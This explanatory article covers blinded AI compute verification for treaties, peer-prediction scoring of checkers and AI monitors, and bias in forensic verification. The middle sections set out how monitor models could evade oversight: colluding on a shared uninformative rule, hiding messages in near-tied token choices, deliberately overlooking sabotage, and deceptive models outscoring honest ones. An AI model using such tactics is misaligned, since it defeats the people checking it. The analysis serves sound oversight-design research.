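A client can also hide the claimed result from the machine that reruns the job. The most detailed proposal for this is *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper considers a possible treaty between rival states, such as the United States and China, that restricts what they do with AI. Each state would want to verify what the other's data centres have computed, without either side revealing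 its secrets.

The system begins with commitments. A commitment is usually a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from the data and that changes completely if anyone alters the data. A hash of the answer alone doesn't hide a short answer, because anyone can hash "safe" and "unsafe" and see which one matches. A checker could also avoid doing the work by submitting a copy of another checker's hash and waiting for the other to reveal the answer. To prevent both, each checker can add a secret random number and its own name to the answer before hashing it.

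In Cankaya's system, the claimant is the state whose data centre is under inspection. The process has five main steps:

1. Devices on the data centre's network cables compute hashes of everything that enters or leaves the AI servers. Both states store the hashes, and the claimant keeps the data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to do this with hardware that neither state has to take on trust.
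2. At any later time, the inspecting state picks a random sample of the hashes. The claimant must produce the matching data in a sealed, guarded environment inside its own facility. It fails the check if the data is missing or does not match the hash.
3. The claimant also states which model, software and hardware it used, and anything else a rerun needs.
4. A small trusted device passes the inputs to a powerful AI chip, which reruns the computation. The device does not pass on the claimed output.
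5. The small device compares the chip's result with the claimed one. If they match, the environment discloses little more than which hashes it checked.

The chip in step 4 is the re-executor, and the small device is the comparator. Cankaya separates them because a chip that can run a large model is too complicated to inspect fully, while a device that only compares numbers can be simple enough to check. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture in a way that is almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

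Cankaya argues that a compromised chip could return the claimed result without running anything if it knew that result, but otherwise could match it only by computing correctly. This is the clearest statement of the case for withholding the answer from an AI re-executor. The argument holds if the chip doesn't know the result, can't guess it, and shares no secret rule with the claimant.

### Getting round the blinding

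The answer can leak through the inputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so rerunning this process is slow. The checker can instead feed the prompt and the finished answer into the model together, as *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does in its own checks. The model then processes all the tokens in parallel, which is often three to five times faster. But this gives the re-executor the finished answer, so the comparator has to withhold something else. Cankaya's example is an activation tensor, a large array of numbers from inside the model.

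Chat records pose a similar problem, because a user's second request usually includes the model's first answer. If the sample contains both requests, the comparator should send the first before the second. Retries are also risky, because a re-executor that receives the same job again can infer that its first result didn't match. If the answer is yes or no, this reveals the correct one.

The claimant also risks a leak, because the inspecting state's equipment handles secret data inside the sealed environment and could return a wrong result on purpose. The failed comparison could then reveal one bit of information to the inspecting state, such as whether a certain phrase appears in the data. Cankaya suggests that the two states agree on how many failed comparisons they will tolerate before they investigate. The limit cannot be zero because hardware sometimes fails by accident.

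Guessing is a serious threat when the expected answer is a short verdict, as the earlier calculation with "fine" and "faulty" items showed. It is unrealistic when the comparator withholds a whole activation tensor, because the checker would have to guess a great many numbers.

A rule agreed beforehand is harder to deal with. If the claimant has secretly altered the design of the chip that the inspecting state uses as its re-executor, the chip could follow the claimant's secret rule and return the same false tensor.

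Cankaya's main protection against this is to use at least three sets of equipment with different hardware, software and suppliers. The claimant trusts one set, the inspecting state trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each set repeats the check, and their results must match before any result leaves the environment. If only one chip follows the secret rule, its result will differ from the others'. Cankaya acknowledges that the sets must not share weaknesses.

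Nobody has tested these arguments in practice. Cankaya published the system as a working draft to invite corrections, hoping that criticism will improve the design before anyone attacks a prototype in the laboratory. One precedent the draft cites is TrustGuard, in which a small device checks an untrusted processor's results before releasing them. Researchers built a prototype of that device from only 3,543 lines of hardware code. But the device repeats the arithmetic itself, so TrustGuard provides no evidence about whether blinding stops an untrusted re-executor from returning false results.

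### Why honest reruns can differ

An exact-match comparator works only if honest reruns give identical results, but rounding often makes them differ on AI chips. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit number format, where the total of 65,504, −65,504 and 1 depends on the order of addition. Adding the first two numbers first gives 0, and the total is 1. Adding the last two first gives −65,503, which the format cannot store, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the total is 0.

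Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which split long sums into parts and then add the parts together. The order of addition, which can change the result, depends on the chip, the software, and often the batch size, which is how many requests the chip handles at once. When Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two Nvidia GPUs, an L40S returned 0 and an A100 returned 0.0020. Changing only the batch size usually changes the result less. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports differences of up to about one ten-millionth with 32-bit numbers and one ten-thousandth with 16-bit numbers, in a model that converts text into coordinates.

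When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one a language model picks, and the rest of the answer then depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to choose the most likely token every time.

### The room that a tolerance leaves

One remedy is to accept results that are close enough, which Karvonen and colleagues do statistically. The claimant and the checker use the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices, and more than 98% of their tokens match. Where they differ, there are usually only two or three plausible tokens. By averaging over about 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly detects a claimant that has secretly used a cheaper 4-bit version of the model.

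This works well against a claimant that cheats all the time, but a single token is usually weak evidence of whether the claimant cheated. A claimant could hide a message in its choices between nearly equal tokens and blame each choice on rounding. The checker also has to allow for more variation if honest claimants use different chips. Karvonen and colleagues found that pooling honest results from two kinds of GPU made it harder to detect a small change in how randomly one model chose its tokens.

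A cheater can also try to make changes just small enough to stay within the tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) tested changes to a model's internal values that were just large enough to alter its output. With 16-bit bfloat16 numbers, many of these changes were about as small as ordinary rounding differences, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. With 32-bit numbers, rounding differences were far smaller than the changes in any successful attack. The attacks also take time to calculate, which makes them difficult in a live service, but the paper treats this as a practical obstacle rather than a guarantee of security.

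Security against attacks depends heavily on how the checker sets the tolerance. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared limits based on the worst possible rounding error with limits based on measured differences between real GPUs. For transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter. Up to 2.4% of attacks on one 8-billion-parameter model succeeded under the worst-case limits, while none succeeded under the measured limits, which also caused no false alarms. A tolerance can therefore be safe against known attacks, but someone has to measure it for each model and operation, and a better attack could still succeed.

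### Making reruns match exactly

The other remedy is to remove the differences, which Verde does with software that forces every GPU to add numbers in the same order. With this software, an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 98% longer to answer prompts and 126% longer to fine-tune. The software currently works only with 32-bit numbers on a single GPU.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a slowdown is usually unnecessary. When Cankaya ran several models repeatedly under fixed conditions, the results were identical to the last bit. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software lets parts of a sum arrive in whatever order they finish. Otherwise, results that look random depend on conditions that someone can record:

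- the type of chip
- the exact model weights
- how the model is divided among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

With this information, the checker doesn't need the same chip. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs. It exactly matched the results of four types of GPU for one of the two main kinds of block in a 4-billion-parameter model. For the more complicated kind, attention, it matched all 71 million numbers compared in a 4,000-token test. Badash and colleagues independently reproduced large matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI models, with no errors on three generations of Nvidia chips.

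Requiring an exact match means a claimant can't blame a difference on rounding. The last digits also become evidence about how the claimant ran the model. If a claimant secretly adds a request to a batch, the rounding in the other results will often change, although some batch sizes produce identical results, particularly when the model is reading a long prompt.

Exact imitation also helps against a secretly altered re-executor. The inspecting state can take a few of the chip's results and recompute them slowly on a processor it trusts. If the choice of results is hidden from the chip, any false tensor it returns may reveal the alteration.

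Cankaya's program handles only dense models, which use all of their parameters for every token. Most leading models use only some of their parameters for each token. These models also gave repeatable results in the tests, with one exception, but nobody has yet imitated them in full. The experiments used only Nvidia chips and did not cover training, where the order of additions more often varies from run to run.

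### Proofs that need no rerun

With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody reruns the job, so there is no re-executor to hide the answer from. The claimant's computer produces a short mathematical proof that a particular model turned a particular input into the claimed output. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less without learning the model's parameters.

The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on much larger numbers and must account for every intermediate value. Proving one step of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The table compares some reported overheads.

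| Method | Reported cost | What has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Refereed delegation with Verde | At least two full runs, each taking about 60% longer for a 1-billion-parameter model on an A100 | At least one of the machines |
| Blinded replay | One rerun of each sampled record | The comparator and the separation between claimant and re-executor |
| Imitating the GPU in software | About 30 server processors for 3,200 records a day from a model using 100 billion parameters per token | The processor that runs the imitation |
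| Zero-knowledge proof | About 13 minutes on an A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens | The cryptography |

The 30 processors are a low estimate. Cankaya calculates that about three could handle the raw arithmetic, and expects imitating the rounding to take at least ten times as much work. With longer texts and ten times as many records, the same calculation gives several thousand processors.

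Sampling reduces the computing power needed for proofs. In Cankaya's working paper, a company with 200,000 GPUs sets aside 100 of them to produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If every proof in a day's random sample is valid, the inspector can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the company's requests broke the rules. A model a hundred times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same guarantee.

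Proving is also becoming faster. Xia and colleagues list a newer system, from Attestable, that proves 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100 GPU. At that speed, 2,048 tokens would take about 40 seconds. The comparison is rough because the two systems use different chips and settings, but Cankaya's estimates may already be too pessimistic.

Rounding is a problem for proofs as well. Most proof systems work with whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU ran. Cankaya considers it an unsolved problem to reproduce a GPU's exact rounding inside a proof. Until someone solves it, a claimant may have to run the model in a format that suits the proof, or the inspector must accept small differences between the proved result and the one the customer received.

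### Exact answers, separation and a sound comparator

Every method that reruns a job relies on the comparator. Comparing two strings of digits is easy, but a treaty would need both sides to believe that the comparator does nothing else. People in nuclear arms control have worked on this problem for three decades, and a review of the field that Cankaya quotes concluded that there is no accepted way to prove that an electronic device has no vulnerabilities. Cankaya's design therefore uses several devices that check one another, and limits the parts both sides must trust to things like glass fibres, which they can examine under a microscope.

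Separation has to cover more than the network, because the claimant might send information past the monitors by other routes. Cankaya's plans therefore include guards, sealed rooms, one-way cables and protection against radio signals. But physical barriers cannot stop two copies of an AI model from following the same rule without communicating.

The answer itself must also be exactly checkable, and a monitor's judgement that "this code is safe" is not. Two honest monitors may disagree because they have different views of which risks matter. If they write explanations, deciding whether the explanations agree takes another capable model, which would itself need checking. If they answer only "safe" or "unsafe", a simple program can compare the answers, but a monitor can guess without examining the code. A referee cannot settle a disagreement by rerunning one step, because "safe" does not become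 arithmetically wrong at any particular step.

A developer could use a bit-exact rerun or a zero-knowledge proof to establish that a particular monitor model read the code and answered "safe". This would expose an operator who never ran the model. But if the model deliberately overlooks sabotage, an exact rerun will reproduce the same "safe" answer.

Some claims about code can be checked exactly. If a monitor reports that a certain input makes the program delete a customer's files, the developer can run the program on that input and see. Running the program on one input can't show that it is safe. The monitor could supply a formal proof that the program never deletes a file without permission, and a simple proof checker could verify it, but to prove the program safe, someone would first have to write down every kind of harm that "safe" is supposed to rule out.

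## Scoring checkers by agreement when nobody knows the answer

Developers often don't know whether a judgement such as "this code is safe" is correct, so they have no answer to hide. They can still send the same program to two monitors and reward them when their verdicts match. However, two monitors that always answer "fine" without reading anything will agree on every program, while two honest monitors that are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes will agree on only 82%.

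Rewarding agreement can also make a monitor hide what it finds, even when its partner is honest. If 5% of programs are flawed and a monitor finds an apparent flaw, its partner will still answer "fine" about 64% of the time, so the monitor will match more often by answering "fine" too.

### Turning a verdict into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a method called peer prediction to remove this second problem. The organiser turns each person's report into a forecast of what another person will report, and pays according to the forecast's accuracy.

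In one example, half of all products are good and half are poor. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of the good products and 45% of the poor ones. After a buyer has a bad experience, there is still a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one, so a reward for agreement would encourage the first buyer to report "good". Peer prediction instead has the organiser turn each report into a forecast of the next buyer's report. A report of "bad" becomes a forecast of 54% good and 46% bad, and a report of "good" becomes 71% good and 29% bad. The first buyer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next buyer's actual report. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. A buyer who had a bad experience scores −0.69 on average by reporting it and −0.75 by reporting "good".

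Miller and colleagues proved that honesty is a Nash equilibrium under this scheme, meaning that nobody gains by being dishonest when everyone else is honest. But everyone always reporting "good" is also an equilibrium. In the example, everyone then scores −0.34 every time, which is higher than the average of about −0.63 when everyone is honest. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) describes this as a common weakness of the early schemes.

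Miller and colleagues suggest having the raters pay for one another's scores, so that they cannot all profit from a joint lie. But honest raters then break even on average, and so do raters who skip the work and always report "good".

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a scoring rule under which checkers gain nothing by giving the same answer every time. They were writing about crowds of online workers and considered tasks with known answers too wasteful at the necessary scale. Their rule relies instead on each worker judging many items. Two checkers earn a point when they agree on a shared item, minus the agreement expected by chance, given how often each says "fine" on other items.

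Suppose monitors A and B both check programs 1 to 4. They agree that programs 1 and 2 are fine and that program 3 is flawed, but only A finds a flaw in program 4. Each monitor also checks four programs that the other doesn't see. A calls two of its four fine, and B calls three of its four fine. If they had answered at random at these rates, they would have agreed with probability ½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼ = ½, or on two of the four shared programs on average. They agreed on three, one more than expected by chance, so each earns one point.

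The table compares this with other strategies. In the last row, both monitors call a program flawed if it has an odd number of lines, which is true of half the programs in each group.

| Strategy | Agreements on shared programs | Agreements expected by chance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A always says "fine", B is honest | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both always say "fine" | 4 | 4 | 0 |
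| Both report the opposite of what they find | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Both go by the number of lines | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A rule that rewards agreement alone would give a monitor four points for always saying "fine" and three for reporting honestly. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives no points for always saying "fine", whatever the other monitor does.

They proved that honest, careful work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. Reporting the opposite pays the same, but they consider it unnatural and risky. The proof assumes that each checker is right more than half the time, cannot tell items apart before doing the work, and doesn't know who else is judging an item, so cannot collude.

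The rule gives very little reward when flaws are rare. For monitors that are right 90% of the time, the average reward is 0.32 points per shared program if half of the programs are flawed, but only about 0.00013 if one in 10,000 is. To compensate for the same checking effort, the developer would have to make each point worth 2,500 times as much. A monitor's total reward would then depend largely on luck, because nearly all of it would depend on a few rare programs.

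### Agreeing on something other than quality

Counting lines, the strategy in the last row of the table, scores twice as high as honesty because it is easy and leaves no room for disagreement, while honest checkers sometimes make different mistakes. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that checkers have only their own judgement of quality to go by. But real programs have many visible features, and two copies of a model could settle on the same one, as with the secret rule about a customer's name, even if neither knows who else is checking.

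Two checkers can therefore gain by abandoning honest reporting together, even when neither would gain by doing so alone. If B is honest, A gains nothing by counting lines instead of reading the code. Once both count lines, neither gains by going back to reading the code, because an honest report would match the other's only by chance.

Monitors can also match their reports to each other's without conspiring. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a review panel who can guess how the computer scientists will see a proposal and is tempted to adjust her report to fit theirs. Similarly, a monitor that predicts others will mark down untidy code may do the same, even if the code works perfectly.

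One remedy is to include some trusted checkers. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that even a tiny chance of being compared with one gives the other checkers a reason to stop answering at random or always saying "fine", provided the points are worth enough to justify the effort of checking. The organiser doesn't need to know which checkers are trusted.

But a few trusted checkers are not enough to stop monitors from counting lines. When compared with another line-counter, a monitor scores two points by counting lines and an average of zero by being honest. When compared with a trusted checker, it scores zero by counting lines and one point by being honest. Honesty therefore scores higher only if more than two thirds of the comparisons are with trusted checkers, and a developer with that many trusted checkers would have little need for untrusted ones.

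### What paid workers did

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people choose the honest equilibrium. They had about 2,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, play a game about Halloween sweets. Three or four players visit a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. Both types give out a mix of M&M's and gummy bears, with 20% M&M's in one and 70% in the other. Each player secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays the players according to how their reports compare.

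Each group played 20 or 30 rounds. Players could see a summary of the others' past reports but could not otherwise communicate. Each received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round, which ranged from $0.10 to $1.50. Gao and colleagues tried four peer-prediction payment rules, with just over 100 games under each:

| Rule | Reward per round if all give the same report | Average reward if all are honest | Games that settled on an uninformative pattern | Games that settled on honesty |
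|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | $0.91 | About 46% on "M&M's" | About 5% |
| 2 | $1.50 for either | $0.98 | 36% on "gummy bears" | Under 4% |
| 3 | $0.80 for either | $0.90 | 11% on near-random reports, under 5% on three against one | None |
| 4 | $0.15 for either | $0.50 | Under 2% on "M&M's" | None |

Under the second rule, both uniform reports paid the same, but gummy bears were slightly more common. In the exit survey, players said they had noticed this and deliberately coordinated on gummy bears. The last two rules made uniform reports unattractive, as the designers intended, but didn't make the groups honest. Some players were honest throughout, including 20% under the third rule and 16% under the fourth.

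In a fifth version, players received $0.90 per round whatever they reported, and two thirds of them were honest in every round. These players also played alone and never saw anyone else's reports, so the payment rule may not explain the whole difference.

The experiment is strong evidence that people can find an uninformative equilibrium without talking to each other, but it is a poor guide to whether peer prediction can motivate people to work. Players only had to report what they had been given, so honesty took no effort. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that nobody told the players that honesty was an equilibrium, though a real organiser would have good reason to tell them. The payment rules also came from an earlier scheme by Jurca and Faltings, so the results don't show how people would respond to Dasgupta and Ghosh's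 rule.

Other evidence is more favourable. Gao and colleagues cite a survey by John and colleagues in which more psychologists admitted to questionable research practices when the survey used the Bayesian truth serum. This related method also asks people to predict how others will answer.

### Peer prediction for language models

A language model has no use for money, but a developer can use the score as a reward in training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had three models of about 7 billion parameters judge whether answers to exam-style questions were correct. They scored each pair of judges by counting how often the two gave each combination of verdicts. The score for a batch of questions is

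(both "correct" × both "incorrect") − (only A "correct" × only B "correct")

The reward multiplies the scores from two batches. A judge that always gives the same verdict gets zero, as before. Over ten rounds, each judge shifted its verdicts in whatever direction raised its reward.

The three judges' majority verdict was then correct on 87.0% of questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, the figures were 70.7% and 60.0%. On the much harder GPQA, they were 22.5% and 18.1%, both below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

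Chen and colleagues proved that honesty is each judge's best strategy whatever the others do, but only if the judges' mistakes are independent. They argue that the mistakes are independent because the judges run separately. But separate models can still make the same mistakes, and one of these judges was the model that had written the answers. The rule is also vulnerable to line-counting. On the four shared programs above, it gives honest monitors a score of 2 and line-counters 4. Chen and colleagues kept the judges close to their original, supposedly honest behaviour, and reported no tests with colluding models.

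Other researchers have evaluated text with similar scores, which measure how much information a response shares with another response to the same task. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) reports that such scores can distinguish pairs of faithful responses from pairs in which one response is problematic, with an accuracy measure of 0.64 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these information-based scores with ordinary AI judges on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They tried to raise both kinds of score without adding content, for example by rephrasing a response or padding it with empty sentences. The AI judges agreed best with human ratings, but the information-based scores were much harder to inflate, because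 rewording a response cannot add information about a reference text that the response's writer hasn't seen. That protection disappears if the writers of the response and the reference share a rule, and Xu and colleagues assume that they do not.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, came closer to testing collusion. In their method, a small "expert" model estimates how likely one participant's answer is, before and after reading another participant's answer. The second participant receives a higher score the more its answer improves the expert's prediction.

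They drew questions from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subjects. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, and then trained it on pairs of answers, one that the expert had scored high and one that it had scored low. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter AI judge.

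Small experts often worked better than large ones. The correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct was 0.19 with a 500-million-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer does more damage to its prediction and earns a lower score. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, about zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

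Qiu and colleagues proved their theorems only for a participant that deceives alone, but they also tested groups of four models in which one, two or three were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. All four participants were copies of the same model. The deceptive ones were told to mislead, but were not told to coordinate their answers or raise one another's scores.

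## Experiments on forensic examiners who know the expected result

Scoring two checkers by their agreement makes sense only if each reaches its verdict independently. In crime laboratories, the person who checks a colleague's conclusion has usually read it first, and researchers have tried to measure how much this weakens the check.

### How examiners make and verify a comparison

Fingerprint examiners compare a latent print, left by accident at a crime scene, with an exemplar, a clear print from a known person. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) describes the procedure. The examiner first decides whether the latent print has enough detail to be worth comparing. If it does, the examiner compares the two prints and reports an identification (the same finger made both), an exclusion (different fingers made them)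 or an inconclusive result. No numerical standard determines how much detail is enough, so examiners rely on their own judgement.

Firearms examiners compare bullets or cartridge cases from a crime scene with ones from a known gun. They can look first at class characteristics, the features that all guns of one design share, such as the calibre and the number of grooves in the barrel. If these differ, the examiner rules out the gun. Otherwise, the examiner compares finer scratches and dents under a microscope and judges whether the marks are similar enough to have come from the same gun.

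A second examiner, the verifier, then checks the result. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways of doing this at the Houston Forensic Science Center. In an ordinary verification, the verifier can read the original examiner's notes and conclusion, but in a blind verification the laboratory hides both. According to Ulery and colleagues, fingerprint verifiers typically know the original conclusion. Laboratories routinely verify identifications, but some don't verify exclusions, so nobody there checks whether an examiner has missed a match.

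The original examiner may know the expected answer too. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) mentions request forms with wording such as "Please match these bullets to this gun". A US database that links images of ballistic evidence also sends out leads with a note that a trained examiner must confirm them.

Under these conditions, verifiers may hardly ever disagree with the original examiner. *Firearm Forensics Is Still Troubled by Systemic Failure*, a 2025 Scientific American opinion article by Scurich, describes a prominent firearms examiner who testified to never having seen a verifier disagree in more than 50 years of practice. This could mean that the original examiners were almost always right, or that the verifiers were not testing their conclusions very hard.

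### Experts who judged their own old cases again

In 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints to compare. They told the experts that the prints came from a well-known FBI mistake, which had wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Each pair actually came from a case in which the same expert had declared a match about five years earlier. Three of the five now decided that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one still declared a match.

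Examiners sometimes change their minds even without a misleading story. Ulery and colleagues gave 72 examiners some of their earlier comparisons again after about seven months, without telling them that they had seen the prints before. The examiners repeated 89% of their correct identifications and changed only about 3% of them to exclusions. With the misleading story, four of the five experts changed their minds, which is a far higher rate, so the story very probably made a difference. But five people are too few to show how large the effect usually is, and few examiners are told that a pair of prints is a notorious error. The story also biased the experts against a match, whereas expectations in ordinary casework mostly favour one.

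Dror and a colleague used more ordinary stories in a second experiment the same year. Six experts each re-examined eight pairs from their own past cases. Half of the pairs came with misleading information, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody when the crime happened. The experts changed 4 of their 24 decisions on these pairs and 2 of their 24 decisions on the others. That difference is too small to tell the effect of the stories from ordinary inconsistency.

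*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a later systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, who found that 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines showed an influence of confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects. This makes it unlikely that the early results were peculiar to fingerprints, though a count of studies doesn't measure how often the bias changes a verdict.

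An expectation can also come from a computer. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates that a computer had supposedly found. The experimenters assigned the computer's similarity scores at random, yet participants thought the candidates with higher scores looked more like the perpetrator. A monitor that can read another monitor's score is in a similar position.

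### Hiding the original conclusion from the verifier

The most direct evidence about verification comes from a European field study of firearms casework by Mattijssen and colleagues (2020). According to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, which assists defence lawyers, the original examiner and the verifier disagreed about the strength of the evidence for 42.3% of conclusions when verification was blind and 12.5% when the verifier could see the original conclusion. The odds of disagreement were therefore about five times as high under blind verification.

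If the two sets of cases were similar, showing verifiers the original conclusion prevented about 30 disagreements per 100 conclusions. Some of those disagreements were probably minor. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (Thompson, 2023) explains that American examiners usually choose between categories such as identification and exclusion, while the European approach is to state how strongly the evidence supports a common source. Two examiners can disagree about that strength even if both think the same gun fired the bullets.

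A higher-ranking examiner's proposed conclusion had about 2.5 times the odds of becoming the final one. Scurich and Albright add that seeing the original conclusion affected verifiers more when it came from someone of higher status, such as an examiner permitted to testify in court.

Nobody knew which guns had fired the bullets in these cases, so the study can't show that blind verification made the final conclusions more accurate. A blind verifier who disagreed with a colleague may have caught a mistake or made one. But the study is strong evidence about whether verifiers judge independently. If they disagree far less often once they know what a colleague thinks, their agreement depends partly on the colleague's opinion and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

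Houston's laboratory, which also plants test cases among its real work, has used blind verification for firearms since 2015. In 8 of the first 40 blind verifications, the two examiners reached different conclusions and had to consult each other. With so few cases, the long-run rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 36%. Hundl and colleagues don't give the rate for ordinary verifications, and the examiners knew the verification was blind, which may have made them more careful. Even so, disagreement in one case out of five is hard to reconcile with 50 years without a disagreement.

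All eight pairs of examiners settled their differences by discussion, without a third examiner. Rank could influence the outcome of such discussions even though the verification itself was blind. Houston's firearms manager therefore helps by recording both initial conclusions before the examiners talk, which serves the same purpose as a commitment.

### How many mistakes a blind verifier would catch

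Ulery and colleagues could measure accuracy because they knew which fingerprints came from the same finger. In their original test, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult. The examiners made only six false identifications. Other examiners judged the same six pairs a total of 143 times without making a false identification. The researchers also gave four of the six pairs back to the examiners who had got them wrong, and none repeated the error. Six errors are not many, but these results suggest that a blind verifier would catch most false identifications of this kind.

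Missed matches, or false exclusions, were much more common. An examiner makes this mistake by deciding that two prints from the same finger came from different fingers. The 72 examiners who took the later retest had made it in 8.8% of their comparisons of matching prints. When Ulery and colleagues gave them 226 of their missed matches again, they repeated the mistake 30% of the time. Based on other examiners' answers to the same pairs, the researchers estimated that an independent second examiner would contradict 81% of missed matches and corroborate the other 19%. If a laboratory had a blind verifier check every exclusion, both examiners would wrongly exclude about 1.7% of matching pairs.

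A contradiction doesn't necessarily produce the right answer. When the examiners judged their own 226 missed matches again, they reported the following:

| Result of the retest | Number of missed matches |
|---|---|
| Correct identification | 47 |
| Inconclusive, or not enough detail to compare | 111 |
| The same false exclusion | 68 |

The examiners corrected only about a fifth of the mistakes. In most of the other cases where they changed their minds, they became unsure. A verifier who reports "inconclusive" still gives a useful warning, but somebody then has to investigate. Ulery and colleagues assume that a contradiction would lead to a rigorous review.

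Examiners who work separately still make correlated errors. A second examiner would corroborate 19% of wrong exclusions, but would wrongly exclude only about 5.5% of the matching pairs that the original examiner had not wrongly excluded. A second examiner is therefore more than three times as likely to miss a match if a colleague has already missed it. Some pairs probably mislead many people, and hiding the original conclusion doesn't make those pairs any easier.

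Ulery and colleagues inferred what blind verifiers would do from the separate answers of examiners who knew they were taking a test. No examiner in the study verified a colleague's work or saw a colleague's conclusion, so the figures can't be compared directly with non-blind verification. Mattijssen and colleagues compared blind with non-blind verifiers but didn't know the correct answers. Together, the two studies suggest that blind verifiers catch many errors and that non-blind verifiers would catch fewer, but neither measured the difference in errors caught.

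### The 2023 firearms test

A 2023 proficiency test shows how badly examiners can do when expectations combine with difficult evidence, though it was not designed to separate the two effects. Collaborative Testing Services, which sells such tests, sent examiners bullets from a known gun and asked whether that gun had also fired four other bullets. It had fired none of them. According to the *PTRC Final Report* (2024) from the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), the known gun and the gun that fired three of the bullets were both CZ 75 pistols, while bullet 4 came from a Desert Eagle pistol, whose barrel leaves visibly different marks.

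Scurich and Albright list the responses:

| Bullet | False identifications | Correct exclusions | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 (20.4%) | 88 (31.4%) | 135 (48.2%) |
| 3 | 51 (18.2%) | 92 (32.9%) | 137 (48.9%) |
| 4 (Desert Eagle) | 1 (0.4%) | 275 (98.2%) | 3 (1.1%) |
| 5 | 53 (18.9%) | 92 (32.9%) | 135 (48.2%) |

On the three difficult bullets, 19.2% of all answers and about 37% of definite answers were false identifications. Sixty-one examiners, or 22%, made at least one false identification.

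AFTE's committee ruled out swapped samples and attributed the results to the examiners' decisions. After hearing from several examiners who had made errors, it gave three recurring reasons. Some had let expectations or irrelevant information influence them. Some had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive results and guessed instead. One of these believed the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive results. Others had treated a lack of clear differences between two bullets as proof that they matched.

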